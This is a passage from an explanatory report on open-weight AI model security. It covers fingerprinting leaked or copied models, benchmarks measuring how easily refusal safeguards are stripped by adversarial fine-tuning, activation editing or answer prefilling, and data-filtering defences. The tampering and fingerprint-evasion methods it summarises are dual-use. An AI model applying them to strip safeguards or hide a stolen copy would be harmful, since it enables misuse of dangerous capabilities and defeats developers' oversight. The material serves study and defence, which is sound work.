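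Suppose Alder, the invented developer, gives its model to 20 partners and plants a different key in each copy. If a copy leaks, Alder can test it against all 20 keys, and a match suggests which partner's copy it was. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false match, the chance of wrongly matching any other partner's key is about 2%. At one in a million per test, it is about 0.002%. This use of GaussMark is promising but appears to be untested. Block and colleagues present the method as a way to recognise text from a marked model, which is easier than telling apart 20 nearly identical copies after someone has fine-tuned one of them.

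Even a reliable match would identify only the copy that leaked. The partner that received it may have been the victim of a theft, or one employee may have acted alone, as Mistral said of the miqu leak. Partners could also find the differences between their copies by comparing them.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public accusation in July 2025 shows that a similarity score is hard to interpret without a known error rate. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen was already free to download, so the dispute was about honesty and credit, not a leak.

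zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that the main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' attention weights. HonestAGI also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the lab said it had built the model itself and had not simply continued training another company's. The lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but little evidence of where the weights came from.

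The correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The October 2026 method also reduces each layer to a summary number and correlates the results, then squares the correlation to get a score. Four of its 90 unrelated pairs scored above 0.9. Pangu and Qwen would score about 0.86, which is below that method's threshold for related models. The comparison is rough because the two methods use different weights, but it shows that unrelated models can correlate at least this strongly.

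HonestAGI's result justified further investigation but was a poor basis for a verdict. Both sets of weights were public, so anyone with enough computing power could have followed up with a test like the one Zhu and colleagues had published five months earlier for models with different architectures.

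## Recognising a leaked model from its answers

A suspect model usually runs behind someone else's website or paid service, and the host has no reason to hand over the weights. Without them, an investigator has to identify the model from its answers to questions. The host may also have fine-tuned the model or given it standing instructions to answer in a different style or under a different name.

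Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model before they share it by training it to give set answers to a few secret questions. A service that gives the same answers is probably running a copy. Developers can instead use the model's natural fingerprint, comparing the service's answers to other questions with those of the original. This needs no preparation, so it also works for a model that has already leaked.

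### Secret questions and set answers

Three researchers at Microsoft, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a planted fingerprint that works like this:

1. The developer chooses ten questions that customers are very unlikely to ask. They can be strings of random tokens or sensible questions about obscure subjects.
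2. It draws up a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, it computes a hash of that question together with the full lists of questions and replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply.
4. It fine-tunes the model until the probability of each chosen reply is at least 90%. The training data also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that the rest of its behaviour stays the same.
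5. To test a suspect service, it asks the ten questions and counts how many answers begin with the chosen reply.

The fine-tuning also covers many different standing instructions. Without this step, an instruction to talk like a pirate made the fingerprint fail. After this training, random-string questions still worked more than 99% of the time under every instruction tested, and sensible questions worked about 83% of the time.

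Russinovich and colleagues planted fingerprints in four models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models then gave the set replies with an average probability of 94% to 100%. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one model lost about 6% of its score on a mathematics test.

### What three matches are worth

Suppose that a model unrelated to the developer's has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each set reply by accident. There are 120 ways to choose three questions out of ten, so the probability of exactly three accidental matches is

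120 × 0.001³ × 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.00000012

or about 1.2 in ten million. Counting four or more matches as well hardly changes the figure. Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches, which happens by accident about 4.5 times in 100,000. An investigator who tested a million unrelated services would expect about 45 false accusations with a threshold of two, and about 0.12 with a threshold of three. A copy that still gave each reply 90% of the time would almost always pass either test.

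The calculation assumes a base rate of one in 1,000. Russinovich and colleagues based this figure on the same four models before planting, when the highest average was about half that. Other models might match more often. At a base rate of one in 100, the probability of three accidental matches would be about 1.1 in 10,000, nearly a thousand times higher.

It also assumes that the matches are independent. One earlier scheme used the same reply for every question, so an unrelated model that often gave that reply could match all ten. The hash makes this much less likely. A model that began every answer with "Sure" would score three matches only if the hash had picked "Sure" for at least three of the ten questions, and the probability of that is about 7 in a million. This figure is safer to use in an accusation because it allows for models that favour one reply.

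Repeating the questions weakens the evidence, because each round gives an unrelated model another chance to match by accident. But after further training on medical conversations, one fingerprinted model needed up to 25 rounds of questions for a 99% chance of giving two set replies. If an investigator asks each question 25 times and counts any match, the probability of two accidental matches rises to about 2.4%, and of three to about 0.16%. The investigator should therefore fix the number of rounds beforehand and account for it when calculating the probability of accidental matches.

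Planting more questions is a better remedy for a weak fingerprint. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports planting up to 24,576 questions in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with little loss of quality. The developer picks each answer at random from *k* candidates and keeps the choice secret, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in *k* chance of matching it. With *k* = 100 and 100 questions, the probability of ten or more accidental matches is about 8 in 100 million. A threshold of ten matches would therefore still identify a copy that had lost 80 of its 100 planted answers.

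### Comparing ordinary answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text as its parent would. They send both models the same random snippets of text, leaving out those with an obvious next word, and compare only the first token of each answer. The similarity score is

μ = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ total prompts

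A score of 42% means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The investigator therefore also compares the suspect with several control models known not to be its parents. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it is significantly more similar to the original than to every control.

In an invented case, a suspect agrees with Alder's model on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 310. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

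*z* = (0.42 − 0.31) ÷ √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5.1

where 0.365 is the average of the two scores. Chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in five million tries. The method makes the same comparison with the other nine controls, using stricter cut-offs to keep the overall risk of a chance result below 5%.

That 5% accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two models built separately from similar data may really be more alike than either is to the controls, and using more prompts makes the test more likely to detect this resemblance. On a benchmark of models with under a billion parameters, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but reduced the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%.

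The choice of controls matters more. With only four controls picked at random, about 55% of accusations were correct on a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on a more varied one. An investigator who suspects a medical model should include other medical models among the controls.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compare how models react when a question changes slightly. A typical unit in a neural network computes *y* = *f*(*wx* + *k*), where *w* is a weight and *f* is a function that can map many different inputs to similar outputs. The gradient, which is the rate at which *y* changes with *x*, is *w* × *f*′(*wx* + *k*), so it has the weight as a factor. For a simplified unit, the researchers calculate that the gradient carries at least four times as much information about the weight as the output does.

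An outsider can't measure a hidden model's gradient, so their method, ZeroPrint, estimates it. It takes two code-completion tasks, makes four variants of each by replacing words with near-synonyms, and sends each of the ten prompts 20 times. Another model converts every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. ZeroPrint then looks for the matrix *J* that best fits

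change in answer ≈ *J* × change in question

and measures the correlation between the suspect's matrix and the original's. Each matrix has almost 590,000 entries, but the method estimates it from only four variants of a task, so the result is rough.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on the developer's access to its own model. The test calculates how probable each token in the suspect model's answers is under the original model and three unrelated ones. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from models derived from it. A small neural network, trained on answers from the original and the three unrelated models, turns these probabilities into a similarity score.

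| Method | Models tested | Descendants detected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, 3,000 prompts | Two benchmarks, over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | 80% to 90% | 5% to 10% of accusations were wrong |
| Shao and colleagues, 200 queries | 149 models from seven base models, 1.1 to 14 billion parameters | 37% | 1% of unrelated pairs flagged |
| Yang and colleagues, 20 queries | Variants of six models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 54% to 100%, depending on the model | 3% of unrelated models flagged |

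ZeroPrint's false-positive rate of 1% is too high for a wide search, as is SELF's, and ZeroPrint would miss most of the copies. Nikolić and colleagues' figures would also be worse in such a search, because most of the models in their benchmarks were descendants.

Results for the same method also vary widely between tests. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For ZeroPrint, Shao and colleagues measured 0.720, Yang and colleagues measured between 0.685 and 0.832, and Wu, Bai and colleagues measured 0.913 in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026). Wu and Bai's own method scored 0.986 on average across four model families. It uses multiple-choice questions with added text that makes the original model switch to an answer it would normally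 reject, and checks whether the suspect model switches too. Other researchers need to confirm the newest scores, since the ranking of older methods depends so much on the test set.

### Resistance to removal

A dishonest host will try to avoid recognition. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten published schemes, most of them planted, against a host who has the weights and knows how the scheme works but does not know the secret questions. The host avoided every match for eight schemes, including Chain & Hash, and 94% and 65% of matches for the other two. The altered models remained useful to ordinary customers. Nasery had helped to design one of the eight, the scheme with up to 24,576 questions, so bias against rivals' work is unlikely to explain the result.

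Researchers also disagree about whether planted answers survive ordinary fine-tuning. Russinovich and colleagues found that their Chain & Hash fingerprints usually did, even after three passes through the new data. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two passes erased Chain & Hash fingerprints entirely. The models and training settings differed, so a developer should test its own fingerprints under the kinds of fine-tuning it expects.

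Newer designs don't rely on a few memorised replies. KinGuard teaches the model a body of knowledge and later checks whether the suspect model has it. This fingerprint survived fine-tuning better than the alternatives and still worked every time when 10% of the characters in the questions were missing. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes the scheme that lost only 65% of its matches. It puts a faint statistical mark on all answers in a whole subject area or language, so a host has no short list of questions to look for.

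These designs are promising, but it is easier to handle routine changes than to withstand someone who has studied the scheme. Wu and colleagues assume that the host doesn't know their questions and will answer them normally. Yang and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat their method to future work, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude them. Shao and colleagues tried two simple forms of evasion. The altered models still had similarity scores of 0.87 to 0.91 with the originals, but the researchers did not report how many copies they would still have detected.

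A host that passes every test may therefore still be running a stolen model. A match is still useful evidence, because evasion hides real matches but does not create false ones.

### False claims of ownership

Someone who claims that a model was copied from theirs may be lying. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt2Fingerprint* that anyone who can query a model can work out a natural fingerprint for it and then claim to own it. *FIT-Print* (2025) addresses a related trick, in which a developer designs a fingerprint that independently trained models also match.

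The hash in Chain & Hash is meant to prevent such claims, because the claimant cannot choose the replies. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 256¹⁰, but a claim needs only two matches, and a cheat can try many lists of questions. If a model's normal answers to the questions all came from the list of 256 replies, about one list in 1,500 would produce two matches by luck, and a computer could find such a list very quickly.

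The claimant can rule this out by committing to the questions in advance. Suppose Alder puts its questions, the list of replies and a long random number into a file on the day it finishes training. It then publishes the file's hash, which reveals nothing about the questions. If a suspect service appears a year later, Alder gives the file to a court or an independent examiner, who recomputes the hash and puts the questions to the service. Alder could not have changed the file without changing the hash. A registry of these commitments should record how many each developer makes, because a dishonest developer could otherwise submit thousands and reveal only one that matched by chance.

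Russinovich and colleagues instead propose settling competing claims by checking whose fingerprint is in the earliest public version of the model. This works for open-weight models, but a closed model has no public version, so its developer needs a dated commitment. *iSeal* (2025) describes another safeguard, a fingerprint that only the holder of a private key can demonstrate.

Once a developer reveals the questions, any host can prepare for them, so they can't be reused. The developer should therefore plant several separate sets and commit to each one.

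### What a match can prove

A service may match because it secretly forwards its customers' questions to the developer's own paid service. This probably breaks the developer's terms, but no weights have leaked. Alder could check by searching its own logs for its secret questions.

Distillation can also make a model resemble the original. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both altered copies and distilled models as derivatives, so a positive result from its method does not show that anyone took the weights. The resemblance varies. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that three distilled models were easy to tell apart from the models they were trained to imitate.

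A match on secret questions is better evidence of copied weights, because a company that distils a model learns from the answers to questions it chose itself, and these are unlikely to include the secret ones. This argument doesn't apply to a mark spread across a whole subject, because a student model can learn the mark from its teacher's answers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use this effect by choosing a model's words so that any student trained on them is easier to detect.

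Shared training data causes a similar problem, because models trained separately on similar texts can behave very similarly. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. A model memorises text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier on. The developer therefore takes a sample of passages used to train its own model, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later passages tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled its data at random, a model trained separately on the same texts should not show this pattern.

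The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but many passages together give strong evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test works best when the service provides token probabilities, though the researchers also got good results by estimating these from text. It needs between 100,000 and several million tokens of queries, and the developer must have kept a record of the order of the training data.

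This is the most convincing of the natural methods because its false-positive rate does not depend on which control models are chosen. However, it proves only that the suspect model depends in some way on the developer's training run. A model distilled from the developer's answers would also depend on that run and might show a weak trace of it.

To trace a leak, a developer can plant a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy, as with watermarks in the weights. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that every pair of copies share at least two questions, so that recipients who compare their copies cannot find and remove all the fingerprints. By their formula, Alder would need at least 380 questions for 20 partners. Chen and colleagues avoid a new training run for each customer by using a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into the necessary changes to the weights.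 They counted a fingerprint as successful if its p-value was below 0.05, which is far too lenient for accusing a business partner.

### Real investigations

Nasery and colleagues cite two real cases from 2024. In one, the developers of Llama3-V had built it from another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit, and they eventually withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. The other is the leak of Mistral's model miqu.

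Kuditipudi and colleagues also used the training-order test to find a labelling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public model that researchers often use. According to its documentation, the model was trained on data with duplicates removed, but the test gave overwhelming evidence that the data still contained them.

In both 2024 cases, the models were already online when people recognised them. A match can support a demand that a host shut down its service and may lead the developer to the source of the leak, but it does not retrieve the weights. If a thief uses a stolen model privately, nobody else can query it, so these methods cannot find that copy.

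## How safeguards are removed and how resistance is measured

A leaked copy that nobody finds keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights. These are fragile because refusal training teaches a model when to withhold an answer but leaves the knowledge behind the answer in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, in initial training on trillions of tokens of text, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

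Refusals depend on only a small part of the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites studies that traced refusal mainly to the first few tokens of an answer and to a single pattern in the model's internal activity. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models than in smaller ones.

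Tampering takes three main forms. Further training changes the weights until the model stops refusing. Direct editing changes particular weights, or the model's internal activity while it runs, without training. Someone running the model can also control how its answer begins, which may get it past the point where it would have refused.

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have seen this happen with ordinary, widely used datasets, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should retest its refusals afterwards.

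### Testing 21 models against nine threats

Claims about tamper resistance have been hard to compare because the designers of each defence chose their own attacks and scoring methods. Casper and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, which is intended to undo safeguards. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. A step usually processes several examples, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but designers still have an incentive to choose weak attacks.

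*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a common test and applied nine threats to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two threats imitated harmless fine-tuning by an ordinary user, six were fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran.

An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings. A program therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each of the 9 threats on each of the 21 models, 7,560 trials in all, and kept the most damaging combination for each pair of model and threat.

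Each trial produced a safety score and an ability score. For safety, an automated grader gave each of the model's answers to harmful requests a mark from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful), based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For ability, the model answered 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers excluded any trial that reduced the ability score by more than 10% of its original value.

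They set this limit because clumsy tampering can ruin a model. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B that one attack produced answered only 18% of the ability questions correctly, down from 59%. A model in that state may agree to harmful requests, but its answers are unlikely to help a criminal. Scoring ability also exposes defences that make a model safe by making it useless.

All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack that raised their harmfulness score above 0.74 and left most of their ability intact. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference, with average scores for the six malicious kinds of fine-tuning ranging from 0.76 to 0.84. Some models had few safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any attack.

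Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it led to an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The 0.35 probably overstates the usual effect, because the search also kept the most damaging settings for the harmless data, which an ordinary user would not be looking for.

Post-training, which developers do after the initial training phase, had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally slightly less harmful after tampering than the base models, while post-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful. The post-trained Llama models seem to have refused about as often as the base models but written better answers when they complied.

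### Models with added defences

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The undefended original had a worst score of 0.88, and a version with a defence called CRL did barely better, at 0.87. Another defence, TAR, lowered the score to about 0.76, but even before tampering that version answered only 18% of the ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Roughly eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

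Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven published defences to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others reduced the Llama models' ability to between 7% and 9%, and the models' average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

The defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence, which the researchers had adjusted for the weaker attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they had adjusted brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. A developer that calls its model tamper-resistant therefore needs to state how strong an attack that claim covers.

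*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, an announcement from the University of Waterloo, which co-led the work, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 350 times that number. A smaller test gave no sign that larger models resist attacks better. After one attack, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. These scores don't measure the resources an attack requires, which do change with model size. Tse and colleagues point out that altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

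TamperBench also tested only models that contain dangerous information but refuse to provide it. It did not test models whose developers had tried to exclude that information.

### Scoring the whole course of tampering

A test before and after tampering does not show how long a safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model repeatedly during adversarial fine-tuning. At each step *t* they calculate a tamper resistance score:

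TRS(*t*) = Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*)

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. Capability is the average share of correct answers on three general tests. The overall index is the area under the curve of these scores from the start of tampering to the end. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers evidently divided the area by the length of the run, making the index an average.

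Take two invented models, Larch and Maple, with checks every 100 steps. Larch's safeguards collapse almost immediately, and Maple's hold until near the end.

| Fine-tuning steps | Larch | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 each time | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 each time |
| 500 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Average of the six checks | 0.25 | 0.43 |

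The two models' scores match at the start and at the end, so a before-and-after test would rate them equal. Maple rates better on the index because the attacker has to work longer on it.

Multiplying the safety and capability scores also penalises a model that is safe only because it barely works. A model with a safety score of 0.9 and a capability score of 0.1 gets 0.09, whereas averaging the two would give it 0.5.

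Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and a Llama 3 model with the TAR defence came last with 0.145 (their text gives 0.161). The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of about 0.75, so the model answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. This fits Hossain and colleagues' findings from testing a TAR model.

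Small differences in the ranking mean little. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so chance can easily shift a single result by five percentage points.

A more basic problem with the index is that very different models can get the same score. A model with safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.4 scores 0.36, and so does a model with safety of 0.4 and capability of 0.9, even though the more capable one is far more dangerous. A model that stopped working whenever someone tampered with it would also score badly, although the public would be well protected. TamperBench handles this case better because it counts an attack that ruins the model as a failed attack. It makes sense to publish the safety and capability curves separately and use the index only to compare models of similar capability.

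### Tampering that needs no training

Most tests of tamper resistance focus on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined tampering methods that involve no training and take fewer resources. It covered three open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its initial training and one with a safeguard meant to make the model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. The methods still substantially increased harmful answers. A developer that tests only fine-tuning could therefore release a model that resists fine-tuning by a skilled engineer but not simpler tampering by someone with much less skill.

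Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including pruning, merging and quantisation. Researchers have not yet studied how well models trained to resist tampering hold up when an attacker makes these changes deliberately.

Even for fine-tuning, the number of steps a safeguard survives is a poor measure of how much protection it gives. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for people who could not do it themselves. If so, a safeguard that survives as many steps as it did last year now protects against fewer people. Measuring the money, time and skill needed to remove a safeguard would be more informative, but it is harder, and the field has no agreed way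 to do it.

### Developers' tests before open release

A developer can attack its own model before publishing the weights, while it can still decide to keep them private. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the model's two versions.

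The researchers assumed that an attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training systems, they made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

It was reasonable to assume such a strong attacker because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a well-resourced group can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for everyone else to use.

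OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528.

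The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. It never outperformed o3, and no model completed any simulated network exercise without hints.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. gpt-oss may therefore have added even less risk than the comparison suggests.

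Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since tested its models Inkling and Inkling-Small in a similar way. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and concluded that they gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already give. The company's post includes no scores. It describes training the models to comply but not to become more capable, so the test appears to have been less demanding than OpenAI's.

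Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, now supports such tests in principle. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Zhipu wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also describes Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model before the weights became public, but that description does not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

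OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on the argument that similar models were already available. This is sensible for a single release but risky as a permanent rule. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the model before it, the last would be 63% more capable than the model before the first release, though no single step would have looked large. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. OpenAI partly did this by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged against a fixed threshold.

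### The limits of worst-case testing

One objection to all these tests is that they cannot show the worst a model could do. A test shows what one team got out of the model, and a team with better data or a new technique might get more. A successful attack proves only that the worst case is at least that bad, so Tse and colleagues overstate when they write that simulated tampering gives an upper bound on worst-case behaviour.

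Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's initial training data.

Testing every attack would be infeasible, because even one kind has many possible settings. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which attacks a good test must include and which are redundant. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to measure how much work that takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

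RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluations suited to open release, because existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four approaches and checks whether 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Stephen Casper co-wrote this study, TamperBench and the paper on open technical problems, so the three are not fully independent.

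Testing is still useful, although the objection is correct. If a developer's own staff can turn the model into a competent weapons adviser, other skilled teams probably can too, so a bad result is close to decisive. A good result is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how hard the testers tried and whether extra effort was still producing gains. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points, which suggests its testers were near the limit of the techniques they had in August 2025. But attackers can use techniques invented later, and a developer cannot withdraw published weights, so it needs to allow a margin for later techniques when deciding whether to publish.

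## Training models to resist harmful modification

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, or fears they will leak, can try to train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data keeps the model from learning it. Other methods suppress dangerous knowledge in a trained model or try to make further training fail.

### Leaving dangerous material out

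In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a second, smaller model, which the researchers had trained to separate threat-related papers from ordinary biology. The first stage cleared more than 90% of documents, so few needed the slower check, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the initial training data.

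The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself hazardous. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop.

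The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

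O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models familiar with the vocabulary.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for toxic language, refusal of harmful requests and some narrow scientific topics. It may also work poorly for hacking, because much of what teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to defend software. They add that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of a filter matter a great deal.

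### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search tool.

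Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is fair when one paper contains the whole answer, but less convincing when the task requires finding and combining many. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful than an unfiltered one.

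### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) labelled individual tokens and hid the unwanted ones during training. It tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

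The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned this badly and also refused many ordinary requests.

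In their fine-tuning test, document filtering added less resistance than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. Compared with RMU, a leading unlearning method, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token filtering, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies covered different subjects and used different models and rival methods, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that "ten times more resistant" describes one comparison rather than filtering in general.

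Labelling errors are a problem for any filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative method that steers unwanted knowledge into a small, known part of the weights during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. When some labels were wrong, this method gave a better balance than filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. The developer could also keep a complete version for trusted users.

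In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents.

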